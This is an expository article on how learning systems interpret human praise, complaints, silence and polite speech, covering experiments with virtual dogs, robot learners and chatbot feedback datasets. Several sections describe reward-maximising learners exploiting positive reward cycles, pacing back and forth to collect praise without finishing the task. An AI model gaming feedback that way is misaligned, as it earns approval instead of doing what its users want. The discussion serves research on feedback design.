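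Of the 39 teachers, 36 produced at least one positive reward cycle. On the slider's scale, the six-step loop through two garden tiles earned an average of +1.20. To avoid relying on the slider's numbers, the researchers also asked the teachers what a dog would prefer, and 35 thought it would prefer two scoldings and four praises to no feedback. For loops through the garden, the researchers counted a cycle only if the teacher's answers implied that the dog would gain overall. According to *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report of the same experiment, only one person's feedback looked designed for a reward maximiser.

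A slider that mixes shocks with scolding could have confused people, since a shock is a physical punishment and a scolding is mainly a message. In Experiment 1b, 40 people therefore used a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 used a verbal one (two strengths of scolding and two of praise). Cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 people with the physical scale and 35 with the verbal one. The verbal result is the more relevant one for evaluative remarks, and it suggests that using words instead of treats neither causes nor prevents cycles.

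The correctness reading didn't fit every teacher. When the researchers grouped similar teachers in Experiment 1a, one group of 15 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another group of 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction. Most of this second group had mentioned the house when describing the goal, so they had understood the task. Their praise seems to have meant that being on the path was allowed.

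This second pattern is bad for both kinds of learner. A reward maximiser can keep earning praise by pacing back and forth on the path. A learner that reads praise as correctness would conclude that walking away from the house is as right as walking towards it. Ho and colleagues suggest that these teachers may have meant to teach "stay on the path" first and the direction later, but they could not do this with 24 unconnected clips.

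### Teaching a dog that responds

Teachers might change their feedback if they saw a dog going round in circles. In Experiment 3a, 180 people each trained one dog for ten "days", using five buttons instead of the slider. A day ended when the dog reached the house or had taken ten steps. Participants expected a bonus based on how well the dog later did on its own.

Six learning programs controlled the dogs. Two treated feedback as a sign of whether an action was correct. One started with all 2,592 possible policies equally likely, and the other included only policies that would make sense if each tile were good, bad or neutral. The other four programs treated feedback as a reward to maximise. Two of these learned by trial and error, and two planned ahead using a map of the grid. Within each pair, one program initially rated untried moves as worthless and the other rated them as promising.

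Teachers got all six kinds of dog to stay on the path about equally well. But they reliably taught the whole task only to the dogs that treated feedback as a message about whether an action was correct. The reward maximisers typically collected praise along the path without going in.

The programs that were better at maximising reward were worse at learning the task. The planners did worse than the trial-and-error learners, and the dogs that expected untried moves to turn out well did worse than those that didn't. When a reward maximiser did learn to go home, it was often because it hadn't found the rewarding loop, so a more capable optimiser would make the problem worse.

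Teachers also didn't cut their praise for intermediate steps when a dog exploited it. They gave slightly more of this praise to dogs that planned than to dogs that learned by trial and error. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 180 people training dogs that never made random moves, and with another 180 training a virtual four-year-old called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on the carpet. Alex's trainers could only praise, scold or give no feedback. The main results were the same in both repeats.

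Ho and colleagues also simulated teachers who gave a large reward for entering the house from the path, mildly punished stepping backwards or into the garden, and gave nothing for progress. All six programs learned the task from this feedback within the ten days, so the human teachers' feedback, rather than a lack of ability or time, had kept the reward maximisers from finishing. Incentives can therefore work when somebody designs them carefully. An engineer could do this for a fixed task, but it is a lot to expect of someone who just wants to say "good" to a robot.

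The experiments are weaker evidence about what teachers *intended*. A teacher might think of praise as an incentive and fail to see that it rewards going in circles. Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create positive reward cycles by mistake. A teacher who keeps praising a circling dog may therefore be sending a message or just planning poorly. The difference hardly matters to someone building a robot, because the feedback misleads a reward maximiser either way.

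It is less clear how far the results extend beyond the grid. All the teachers were online participants, the task had nine tiles, and the dogs had no preferences of their own. Real dogs get tired and real robots drain their batteries, and a penalty for every step would make some loops no longer worthwhile. The short loop in the example above earns an average of half a reward per step, so the penalty per step would have to be at least half the value of praise to remove the gain entirely.

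### Does praise depend on what the learner usually does?

MacGlashan and colleagues tested the advantage reading with a similar virtual dog. They told online participants that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a goal while avoiding green tiles, and showed them what each kind of dog did. The dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the green tiles but was longer than necessary.

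People gave different feedback on the same first step depending on the dog's past. On a scale from −50 to 50, feedback averaged +9.8 for previously bad dogs, −18.3 for alright dogs and −10.8 for good dogs. A system built on a fixed score for each action can't account for why some people praised the step and others punished it.

The averages don't exactly match the advantage function. For a dog that always takes the alright route, taking it again has an advantage of zero, yet these dogs got the lowest average score, although the difference between them and the good dogs wasn't statistically significant. The correctness reading explains the low score better, because the alright route was never the right one. Participants may have judged the route against the target and made an exception for a dog that had clearly improved. Seeing the same mistake for the third time may also have annoyed them.

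Ho and colleagues found a similar mixture when people taught one dog whose improvement the researchers had programmed in advance. After two perfect days, 37 teachers still gave the correct steps along the path an average of about 0.65 on a scale from −1 to 1. In a longer version, 41 teachers gave about 0.43 after seven perfect days. By then the six-step loop no longer earned a reward clearly above zero. Praise fell as the dog improved, as the advantage reading predicts, but that reading also predicts that praise would fall to zero.

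Listeners may also take expectations into account. Ho and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer, which found that people responded well to praise from a teacher who didn't know their ability, but badly to praise and well to criticism from one who did. This is presumably because praise for an easy task suggests that the teacher expected little.

In a demonstration with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that built on earlier training, such as going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, partly because it kept forgetting what it had learned. One of the researchers did all the training and deliberately gave less praise as the robot improved, which favoured COACH because it was designed for that style of feedback.

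TAMER forgot, and lukewarm praise lowered the weight for pink squares in the earlier example, because both learners treat a score as the correct value of what the robot did. Weak praise can therefore turn the robot away from the action that was praised. Suppose it predicts +19 for charging in the living room and +17 for the hallway, and the owner says only "good" (+13) in the living room. If the robot corrects half the error, its prediction for the living room falls to 16, and next time it goes to the hallway. MacGlashan and colleagues produced the same effect on purpose by following many rapid rewards with a single one. Under COACH, by contrast, any positive feedback strengthens the behaviour.

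COACH can also work with an owner who is too generous. Its guarantee holds if the average feedback equals Qπ minus any amount that doesn't depend on the action, so adding the same bonus to every remark in a situation makes no difference in the long run. COACH guarantees only that learning will reach a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

A designer rarely knows which reading an owner has in mind, so one algorithm that works for all of them would help. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) show in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that the original COACH can learn the wrong policy because it ignores the discount rate. They prove that a modified version, E-COACH, converges whether feedback gives the true reward for each step, marks each action as correct (1) or not (0), or reports the action's advantage.

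In their proof for correct-or-not feedback, the marks are treated as rewards, and the largest possible total is a 1 at every step for ever, which only the target policy can achieve. This assumes that the agent can stay correct indefinitely. In the dog task, the marks stop at the house, and circling earns more than going in. If the owner kept rewarding the dog for staying inside, being correct for ever would be worth 10 with γ at 0.9, more than any loop. So the guarantee doesn't cover tasks that end on completion, which include much of what people ask robots to do.

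### Punishment as a message

Evidence about punishment bears more directly on intention. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which people expected a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one, and in some situations systematically preferred the harmless one. People also looked for the message behind a punishment, and expected someone to learn more from the punishment when its message was easier to infer.

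If punishment worked only as an incentive, harmless punishment would have no effect. The finding fits criticism well, since "not there" doesn't penalise a robot unless an engineer decides that it should. However, the experiments concern what people expect punishment to achieve, not what the punished person learns. They also don't cover praise, which may work differently.

People punish for reasons other than sending a message. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* reports that people paid to punish unfair behaviour even when the target would never find out. They punished more often and more heavily when the target would know, so the chance to send a message added to a desire to punish that they already had. Similarly, an angry owner who shouts at a robot may be venting as well as teaching.

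If a remark is read as a message, its meaning also depends on the listener's beliefs about the speaker. *What people learn from punishment* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2025) models how observers can draw opposite conclusions from the same punishment. Some learn that the act was wrong, while others lose respect for the authority, and both responses can be reasonable given what each observer believed beforehand. A robot that takes every complaint as evidence about correctness cannot conclude that a visitor's complaint is better evidence about the visitor than about the kitchen.

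### Sentiment scores in the reward slot

Using sentiment scores as the reward in a standard reinforcement learning algorithm treats praise as a reward to maximise, which is the interpretation these experiments support least.

Suppose the owner says "good" (+13) whenever the robot reaches the living-room door and "great" (+19) when it docks, which ends the task. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, going through the door and then docking gives a return of 13 + 0.9 × 19, or about 30. Repeatedly stepping back into the hall and returning to the door gives about 68, if the owner keeps saying "good" and is silent in between. A real owner would soon object, but might use a phrase that scores zero, such as "What are you doing?"

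Scoring only complete runs removes loops within a run, but the robot might still undock just to dock again and hear another "great". Learning reward weights by regression, as Sumers and colleagues do, doesn't rule this out either, because the robot then maximises the reward it has learned. If one of its features is "moved towards the living room", praise gives that feature a positive weight and the pacing returns. A feature that describes a lasting result, such as "the battery is full in the morning", is much safer because the robot can't be rewarded for it twice in a night.

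A designer can also keep the sentiment score but change how the learning algorithm uses it. For remarks about single steps, the score can replace the advantage in a COACH-style update. It can also be treated as evidence of correctness, with the sign showing whether the action was right and the size showing how strong the evidence is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to neural networks, reduces feedback to −1, 0 or +1, so the feedback sets only the direction of each change. Discarding the size of a sentiment score in this way loses little, because the size is so unreliable.

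Each option has a drawback. If an owner who is pleased to see the robot leave the kitchen makes ten encouraging remarks about the hallway, a correctness reader needs ten equally strong complaints to get back to even odds, unless it gives old remarks less weight. An advantage reader adapts to a changing standard but doesn't learn why the living room is better, so it can't apply the lesson in a holiday flat. For step-by-step praise, I would accept either drawback before letting a robot add up compliments, because a better optimiser would only be better at finding a loop of actions that keeps earning praise.

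## Does it help to infer what the speaker leaves unsaid?

On Wednesday the household robot charges in the living room again, and its owner says nothing. If praise tells the robot which actions are right, the absence of praise may be informative too. A *literal reader* uses only the sentiment and references stated in the words, so it learns nothing from the silence. A *pragmatic reader* also infers what the speaker meant from what they left unsaid and why. It might conclude that the owner is content, or is withholding the usual "good" because something was wrong. The right conclusion depends on the owner's habits.

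### Silence

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, describe a trainer's habits with three numbers. After each action the trainer judges whether it was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε. A trainer who thinks the action was correct stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise praises it. A trainer who thinks it was wrong stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise criticises it. This gives the probability of silence in each case:

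$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

Suppose an owner praises 90% of correct actions, criticises 20% of wrong ones and never misjudges. Then the probability of silence is 0.1 after a correct action (μ⁺) and 0.8 after a wrong one (μ⁻). If the robot thought beforehand that its action was as likely to be right as wrong, silence lowers the probability that it was right to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 0.11, so this owner's silence is almost as informative as criticism. If another owner criticises 90% of mistakes and praises only 20% of correct actions, silence raises the probability to about 0.89.

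These habits don't affect how strongly praise suggests that an action was correct. If ε is 0.05, a "good" from either owner multiplies the odds by 19. An owner who seldom praises correct actions also seldom praises wrong ones by mistake, so the ratio between the two stays the same.

Loftin and colleagues built two learners on this model. SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) keeps a probability for each action in each situation and updates it after every response, including silence. The designer has to specify μ⁺ and μ⁻ in advance. I-SABL, where the I stands for "inferring", estimates the trainer's habits as it learns. It starts with a random guess at the correct policy and works out which habits would explain the feedback if that guess were right. Then, for each situation, it picks the action with the highest value of

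$$\alpha\,(\text{praises} - \text{criticisms}) + \beta \times \text{silences}$$

and repeats both steps until its policy stops changing. The number α is positive. β is positive if the trainer seems to go quiet after correct actions and negative if the trainer seems to go quiet after mistakes. Situations with plenty of explicit feedback therefore reveal the trainer's habits, which tell the learner how to read silence elsewhere.

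The researchers tested both learners with volunteers who taught a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points, and the dog ran in one of four directions. The trainer could press one key to reward the dog, another to punish it, or do nothing. In the first experiment, 71 of 126 people finished training at least one dog. SABL learned a perfect policy in 53% of sessions. A learner modelled on TAMER, which averaged numerical rewards and skipped silences, did so in 17%. Another modelled on Cobot, which counted each silence as a reward of zero, did so in 19%.

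This large difference doesn't show whether interpreting silence helps, because SABL set μ⁺ and μ⁻ equal and so also ignored silence. Its advantage probably came from treating feedback as evidence of correctness. SABL also counted only the last key press in each round, which let trainers correct a mistaken press.

The second experiment did test learning from silence. Of 43 people, most with dog-training experience, 26 finished at least one session. I-SABL learned a perfect policy in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. Both algorithms took about equally long to get three quarters of the policy right, and I-SABL did better only after that. It needs some explicit feedback before it can infer what a trainer's silence means.

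Dog trainers may be unusually good subjects for such a learner because many of them reward good behaviour and ignore the rest. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) compared the volunteers with paid online workers who trained a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow on the same task.

| What the trainer usually commented on | Volunteers' sessions | Online workers' sessions |
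|---|---|---|
| Correct and wrong actions | 93 | 446 |
| Correct actions only | 125 | 59 |
| Wrong actions only | 6 | 4 |
| Neither | 3 | 10 |

More than half of the volunteers' sessions relied on praise alone, compared with 11% of the online workers'. The agent's appearance made no significant difference. Suppose that trainers stay silent 10% of the time in cases where they usually comment and 90% of the time in cases where they usually don't. If we leave out the few trainers who rarely commented at all and start from even odds, the chance that an action was right is 18% when a random volunteer stays silent and 36% when a random online worker does. A robot programmed with the 18% figure would treat silence as stronger evidence of a mistake than it is if its owner gives feedback like the online workers.

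People can also change how they give feedback. In the first volunteer experiment, 85% of sessions kept to one pattern throughout, but one trainer described rewarding every correct response at first and only random ones later, while ignoring mistakes all along. Cobot's best trainers also went quiet. For the owner who praises 90% of correct actions, with ε set to 0.05, one "good" multiplies the odds by 19 and each silence divides them by about 5.7, so two silent evenings outweigh one compliment. If this owner stops commenting because the robot has obviously learned where to charge, the robot's odds for the correct location will fall. I-SABL cannot represent such a change because it estimates one set of habits from the whole history.

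The model also assumes that the trainer saw the action. If the trainer is in the room only half the time and the robot can't tell when, silence follows 55% of correct actions and 90% of wrong ones. Silence then lowers the probability that the action was correct only to 0.38, instead of the 0.11 it would be if the trainer were always watching. TAMER's policy of skipping silences is reasonable for a robot that can't tell whether anyone is watching.

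A designer can avoid some of this guesswork by telling people how the learner will interpret silence. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) asked 26 people to judge moves in videos of the game Pac-Man by pressing one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. On average, they stayed silent 30% of the time. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would treat silence as a sign that it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would treat silence as a sign that it could have done better. Everyone judged the same videos again, mirrored to look new.

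The instructions changed how useful the feedback was. On one of the two boards, a learner without a teacher averaged 354 points. It averaged 413 with feedback given under the original instructions, 410 when silence meant "could be better" and only 371 when silence meant "no mistake". *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, adds that the learner had to interpret silence in line with the instructions to do well. For a household robot, a sentence in the manual about how to give feedback might help more than a better estimate of μ⁺.

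### What teachers don't bother to say

Speakers also leave things out of their remarks. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that conversation works because speakers generally follow certain *maxims*, and listeners rely on this. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more, and under the maxim of relation, they say what is relevant. Sumers and colleagues turned each maxim into a rule and added both to their literal reader, the regression that converts sentiment scores into reward weights.

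The rule based on quantity counts neutral wording as mild praise, with a score of +15. A teacher in the shape-collecting game who typed "pink circles" usually meant that pink circles were good, and left out "are good" because it seemed obvious. The rule matters because a regression treats a score of zero as evidence that the shape is worthless. With the settings from the pink and blue example, a literal reader that scores "pink squares" as zero keeps the weight at 0, but the variance of its estimate drops from 25 to about 0.5, which makes the estimate that pink squares are worthless almost certain. The pragmatic reader sets the weight to 14.7.

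The rule based on relation lowers the weights of all features the remark didn't concern. After each normal update, the learner makes a second one with a score of −30 for those features. If this score applies to the combined weight of the other eight kinds of object, the remark "pink squares" lowers each of their weights by about 3.7.

Grice's maxim doesn't justify giving unmentioned features a negative weight. If someone doesn't mention blue circles, they may not care about them, which supports a weight near zero. The rule probably did little harm in the game, because teachers seldom described bad objects, so a kind that nobody mentioned was unlikely to be one of the good ones. In a home, people leave out many important things. An owner who comments only on charging spots never mentions that the robot should avoid running over the cat, and under this rule each of those comments would lower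 the value of avoiding the cat.

Sumers and colleagues developed their learners using the messages from the 104 human pairs in their first experiment. Each round of the game offered twenty objects, five in each corner, and the learner had time to reach only one corner. This left 124 possible sets of objects to collect.

They then recruited another 148 people to each teach one of three artificial learners: the literal reader, the pragmatic reader or the neural network. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the maximum. For the replays, the researchers gave each learner the messages that one teacher had sent to a human partner. For the last column, each learner learned only from descriptive remarks, drawn from many teachers.

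| Learner | Live teacher | Replayed messages | Descriptive remarks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal reader | 34.7 | 30.6 | 40.6 |
| Pragmatic reader | 42.8 | 38.2 | 58.2 |
| Neural network | 35.0 | 25.3 | 53.2 |
| Human | 44.3 | – | – |

With live teachers, the pragmatic reader scored an estimated 7.8 points higher than the literal one (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). It came close to the human learners, even though they saw their score after every round and so had information about the objects' values that the programs lacked. However, people could do better than the human learners' score of 44.3, because the researchers kept pairs in which the learner ignored the teacher or the teacher misunderstood the task.

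The pragmatic rules helped most with descriptive remarks, where they added almost 18 points. This is probably because a description often names one kind of object and leaves eight unmentioned, so the relation rule can draw inferences about those eight. An evaluative remark, by contrast, concerns everything the learner has just collected. Descriptions also mattered most in the early rounds, when the learner knew least. Sumers and colleagues tested the two rules only in combination, so most of the gain could have come from either one.

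The neural network was small, with a single hidden layer of 128 units, and had no rules about what teachers leave out. The researchers always tested it on teachers and preferences it hadn't seen in training. It did better than the literal reader on descriptions pooled from many teachers but only matched it with a single live teacher, perhaps because one person's odd phrasing can mislead the network for a whole game.

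The model may have trouble with negative descriptions such as "yellow is bad" because it seems to have learned that naming a colour means the colour is good, as was usually true in its training data. This resembles the rule about neutral wording, but it applies whether or not the wording is neutral. A household robot that learned the same thing would respond to "I don't like you in the kitchen" by going there more often.

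### Unmentioned need not mean bad

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, use a more careful version of the relation rule. They ask a person which of two options is better and which features made the difference. The system then treats the features the person didn't mention as irrelevant to that choice.

Suppose someone prefers one mushroom to another and explains that the colour and smell decided it. The mushrooms also differ in texture, shape, height and weight. The system creates new training examples by swapping some or all of these four features between the two mushrooms, on the assumption that the person would still prefer the one with the colour and smell they chose. Four features allow fifteen swaps, so one answer yields sixteen examples, including the original.

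This approach is safer for things that people take for granted. If a robot left the cat alone in both runs being compared, swapping that feature changes nothing, and the learner concludes nothing from the fact that the owner didn't mention it. The researchers also limited the swaps to values that appeared in the pair, so the learner assumes only that the difference in height didn't matter here, not that height never matters.

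In an experiment with 36 people, twelve for each type of question, a learner that used explanations and feature preferences needed fewer answers to reach an accurate reward function than one that used plain comparisons. The advantage was greatest when only a few features mattered. People who gave explanations took no longer and felt no more frustrated than people who only compared. Those who had to judge every feature separately took longer and felt more frustrated.

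The researchers also tested the method on 20 sets of flight preferences, using GPT-4 to pick out the features that people had mentioned. Lin and colleagues had collected these preferences in 2022 for a system that infers rewards from instructions rather than from remarks on past behaviour. The method still beat plain comparisons on this messier language. But the researchers had given the trainers in the mushroom task a reward function, so those trainers knew exactly which features counted. An owner explaining a gut feeling may leave out the feature that caused it.

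### "It wasn't terrible"

Politeness makes it harder to tell what a speaker has left out. An owner who thinks the robot laid the table badly may say "It wasn't terrible". VADER reverses the sign of a negated word, so it would score this as praise.

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, model a speaker who wants to be informative and also kind. The simpler version of their model gives each possible remark *w* a value:

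$$U(w; s) = \phi \ln P(s \mid w) + (1-\phi)\, E[V \mid w]$$

Here *s* is the speaker's real opinion, on a scale from zero to three hearts. *P*(*s* | *w*) is the probability that a literal listener would guess that opinion from the remark *w*, and *E*[*V* | *w*] is the number of hearts that listener would expect. The weight φ is 1 for a speaker who cares only about informing and 0 for one who cares only about kindness. The full formula also subtracts a small penalty for longer remarks, which the example below omits.

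Suppose "bad" fits zero or one heart, "wasn't terrible" fits one to three, "good" fits two or three, and "amazing" fits only three. The speaker chooses among the remarks that fit, with probabilities proportional to e^U. An owner who would give the table one heart can say only "bad" or "wasn't terrible". "Bad" is more informative because it leaves two possible ratings instead of three, so an owner who cares only about informing says "wasn't terrible" 40% of the time. But "wasn't terrible" implies a higher rating, averaging two hearts compared with half a heart for "bad", so an owner who weights both goals equally says it 63% of the time. That owner says it only 39% of the time for two hearts and 18% for three, because kinder remarks are then also true.

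A listener can reason backwards from these percentages. The table shows what three listeners would conclude from "It wasn't terrible" if they had no opinion beforehand.

| Real opinion | Literal listener | Listener who expects only informing | Listener who expects both goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One heart | 33% | 41% | 53% |
| Two hearts | 33% | 41% | 32% |
| Three hearts | 33% | 19% | 15% |
| Average | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

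If zero hearts is a sentiment score of −30 and three hearts is +30, the literal listener scores the remark +10 and the listener who expects politeness scores it about +3. From a score of +3, the robot would learn very little, which is better than learning that it laid the table well.

To test their model, Yoon and colleagues asked 202 people what a character called Ann would say to Bob about something he had made or performed, such as a poem. They told participants how many hearts Ann thought it deserved and whether she wanted to be informative, kind or both. Participants built her remark by combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When Ann wanted to be both and thought the poem deserved zero hearts, people favoured remarks like "It wasn't terrible". The strict meanings in the example above rule out such remarks about a poem that deserves zero hearts,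 so the robot should probably discount them even more.

The two goals weren't enough to explain these choices, so Yoon and colleagues added a third, to *appear* both honest and kind. The model with all three goals accounted for the data at least 50,000 times better than any version with fewer. When Ann wanted to be informative and kind, the model's weights were 0.36 for informing, 0.11 for being kind and 0.54 for how she would come across. On this account, people say "It wasn't terrible" largely because it shows that they are trying to be tactful without lying.

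A listener can use the same reasoning to estimate how kind a speaker is. "Amazing" could mean that the poem was excellent or that Ann was being nice, while "terrible" is hard to explain unless she meant it. If a robot's owner calls everything it does amazing, the word carries no information, and the robot should give much more weight to the rare complaint.

People may not be this tactful with machines. Ann was talking to someone who had written a poem, whereas a robot vacuum has no feelings to hurt. Sophie's trainers did praise a robot that was mostly getting things wrong, which suggests that at least some people soften their feedback. Word choice also depends on custom. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* models polite speech as a mixture of calculated benefit and what other people in the community usually say. If "not bad" is how an owner's family expresses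 approval, the owner didn't choose it over "good" to hide anything, and a robot that discounts it will underestimate the praise.

### A wrong idea of the speaker

All these methods depend on a model of the speaker, and a wrong model can be worse than none. Loftin and colleagues tested this with simulated trainers in a grid world where the learner had to identify the right policy among 192. The table gives the average number of steps the learner needed. The last three columns are versions of SABL with fixed assumptions about the trainer.

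| What the trainer mostly did | I-SABL | Assumed comments on both | Assumed mostly praise | Assumed mostly criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on both | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Praise correct actions | 69 | 153 | 65 | Failed in most runs |
| Criticise mistakes | 76 | 191 | Failed in most runs | 51 |

SABL learned more than twice as fast when it interpreted silence correctly as when it ignored it. When it interpreted silence backwards, it usually never learned the policy, because it treated uncorrected mistakes as successes or unpraised successes as mistakes. I-SABL avoided both problems. With a trainer who mostly criticised, it needed about 15 explicit responses, compared with 37 for the version that ignored silence. But these trainers followed I-SABL's own model exactly and never changed their habits, so the results show how it performs in ideal conditions.

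Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied the same danger with demonstrations instead of remarks. In their example, a robot watches someone walk along a pavement and tries to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. A person who is just going somewhere might use either if both are allowed, while a person who is teaching would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. Starting from even odds, a robot that assumes the first kind of person lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one third. A robot that assumes a teacher lowers it to zero, which may be wrong if the person was just going somewhere.

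They prove that this asymmetry holds in any task where the human and the robot share a goal. They call a human who teaches, or a robot that expects teaching, *pedagogic*. Leaving ties aside, the possible pairs rank from best to worst like this:

1. Pedagogic human, pedagogic robot
2. Pedagogic human, literal robot
3. Literal human, literal robot
4. Literal human, pedagogic robot

Each robot is the best possible partner for the kind of human it expects, so pedagogic and literal humans each do best with the matching robot. A pedagogic human also adapts to a literal robot, and so does at least as well with it as a literal human would. A robot that expects too much of the speaker therefore does no better than one that expects too little.

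Milli and Dragan tested both robots on demonstrations from 60 people, some of whom knew that a learner would see them. Even with the people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot identified the reward function slightly less often than the literal one, although the difference wasn't significant. The proof implies that the pedagogic robot should do better when people really are teaching, but only 70% of these teachers fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. In simulations, this much variation lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy by about ten percentage points and barely affected the literal robot. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's behaviour better didn't help.

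In the shape-collecting game, by contrast, the pragmatic reader did best with live teachers. The most likely explanation is that Sumers and colleagues based it on two habits they noticed in messages from the same game, instead of assuming an ideal teacher. They wrote a rule for each habit and adjusted the −30 until it worked well. I-SABL also bases its model of the trainer on the trainer's own behaviour. When the robot has data on how these particular people talk about this task, the evidence supports inferring what they leave unsaid. There is much less support for building in a theory of how a sensible speaker would behave, and a robot that has only the theory should probably stay close to the literal meaning.

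### What language models might add

Language models are trained on a lot of polite, terse and indirect speech, so they may already have learned what people tend to leave out. *PragReST* (2026) trains models to interpret a remark by comparing it with what the speaker would probably have said if they had meant something else. The "wasn't terrible" example uses the same reasoning, but with formulas instead of words.

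Most of the research on politeness tests language models as speakers. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI situations like Ann's and fitted Yoon and colleagues' formulas to the models' answers. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the models' choices in the expected directions, but further than they shifted people's. Zhao's *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* found that models with at least 70 billion parameters reproduced key effects from earlier research on polite speech.

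These results suggest that language models can identify when people soften criticism. But no published work seems to test whether a model that interprets silence or politeness in this way learns a more accurate reward function from people's feedback. Researchers could run part of such a test on Sumers and colleagues' data, because the true value of every object is known. They could give a current model each teacher's messages, once with instructions to use only what the teacher stated and once with instructions to consider what the teacher left out, and compare the reward weights it infers.

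## Can users' praise and complaints train a language model?

Chatbot users also write things like "great, thanks" or "that's wrong", usually to get a better answer rather than to teach the chatbot. Two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, each contain about a million chatbot conversations, far more than any robot's owner could supply.

In the basic method, a program searches the conversations for follow-up messages that judge the previous answer and labels each message as praise or a complaint. Training then makes the model more likely to give the praised answers and less likely to give the criticised ones. This applies the scalar reading to text, with the conversation so far as the situation, the whole answer as the action, and the language model as the policy.

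### Finding the remarks

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) started with 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of chats in which people tried out 25 models. They removed conversations that were offensive or not in English, and 77 of the remaining 223 contained feedback.

| What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
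| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for something that was missing | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praises or thanks the model | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Only the last two types, 22 of the 101 cases, are purely evaluative. A user who asks the same question again hasn't said anything negative, but the repetition suggests the first answer missed the point. A word list like VADER's would usually score such a message at about zero.

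The researchers then had an open language model, Mixtral-8x7B, look for the same five types. It flagged 134 passages in the hand-labelled conversations, of which 58 were right and 76 were wrong. It missed 43 real cases but never confused praise with a complaint. The prompt had to describe the types. When it asked only for passages that showed how satisfied the user was, the model returned 693, none of which matched a hand-labelled case.

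The model detected about 174,000 remarks in the full collection, with roughly fifteen complaints for every piece of praise. Sophie's trainers, by contrast, gave mostly positive rewards. They had agreed to teach a robot, whereas a chatbot user gains nothing by saying thanks but can get a better answer by complaining.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from both collections. More than half of the messages in later turns contained feedback, and complaints were common while praise was rare. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, correctly classified 55.4% of the messages as praise, complaint or neither. It found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged wasn't feedback. Current models would probably do better, but the task isn't trivial for people either. When two of the researchers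 labelled the same conversations, their agreement on these three categories was 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The amount of feedback researchers find also depends on how they define it. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, and it classed 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. Some of the difference comes from how researchers treat follow-up questions. Liu and colleagues, for example, treat a user's request to label the y-axis of a plot as a sign that the first plot fell short. Peng and colleagues later added a category for relevant follow-up questions and counted them as mildly positive because they show that the user is engaged. The same question could therefore lower an answer's probability in one system and raise it in the other.

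### Training on polarity alone

The simplest way to use these labels is to discard the complaints and train the model to reproduce the praised answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did this with about 8,400 answers and three models previously trained only to continue text. In blind comparisons, a human judge preferred the newly trained version of the largest model, Mistral-7B, to the original 77% of the time.

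Most of this improvement had little to do with praise. When the researchers trained Mistral-7B on praised answers, GPT-4 preferred the result to the original model 78% of the time, compared with 75% when they trained it on the same number of randomly chosen answers. A model that hasn't been trained on conversations can learn a lot from any competent ones.

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul et al., 2024) provides better evidence that approval itself can teach a model. Apart from 25 games between people used to start it off, the model learned only from its own moves in a game. A person sees ten abstract shapes and describes three to five of them, and the model has to select exactly those. The person can correct the model only in words, such as "try again". After each round of about 330 games, the original version of the model judged from the person's reactions in the transcripts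 whether each move had been right. The researchers then retrained the game-playing model on the approved moves.

Over six rounds, the success rate rose from 31% to 82%. When the researchers tested the starting version again at the end, it succeeded 33% of the time, so the improvement didn't come from people learning to give clearer descriptions. The model was bad at the game but could still judge reactions, because "great" and "not again" mean much the same thing in any task.

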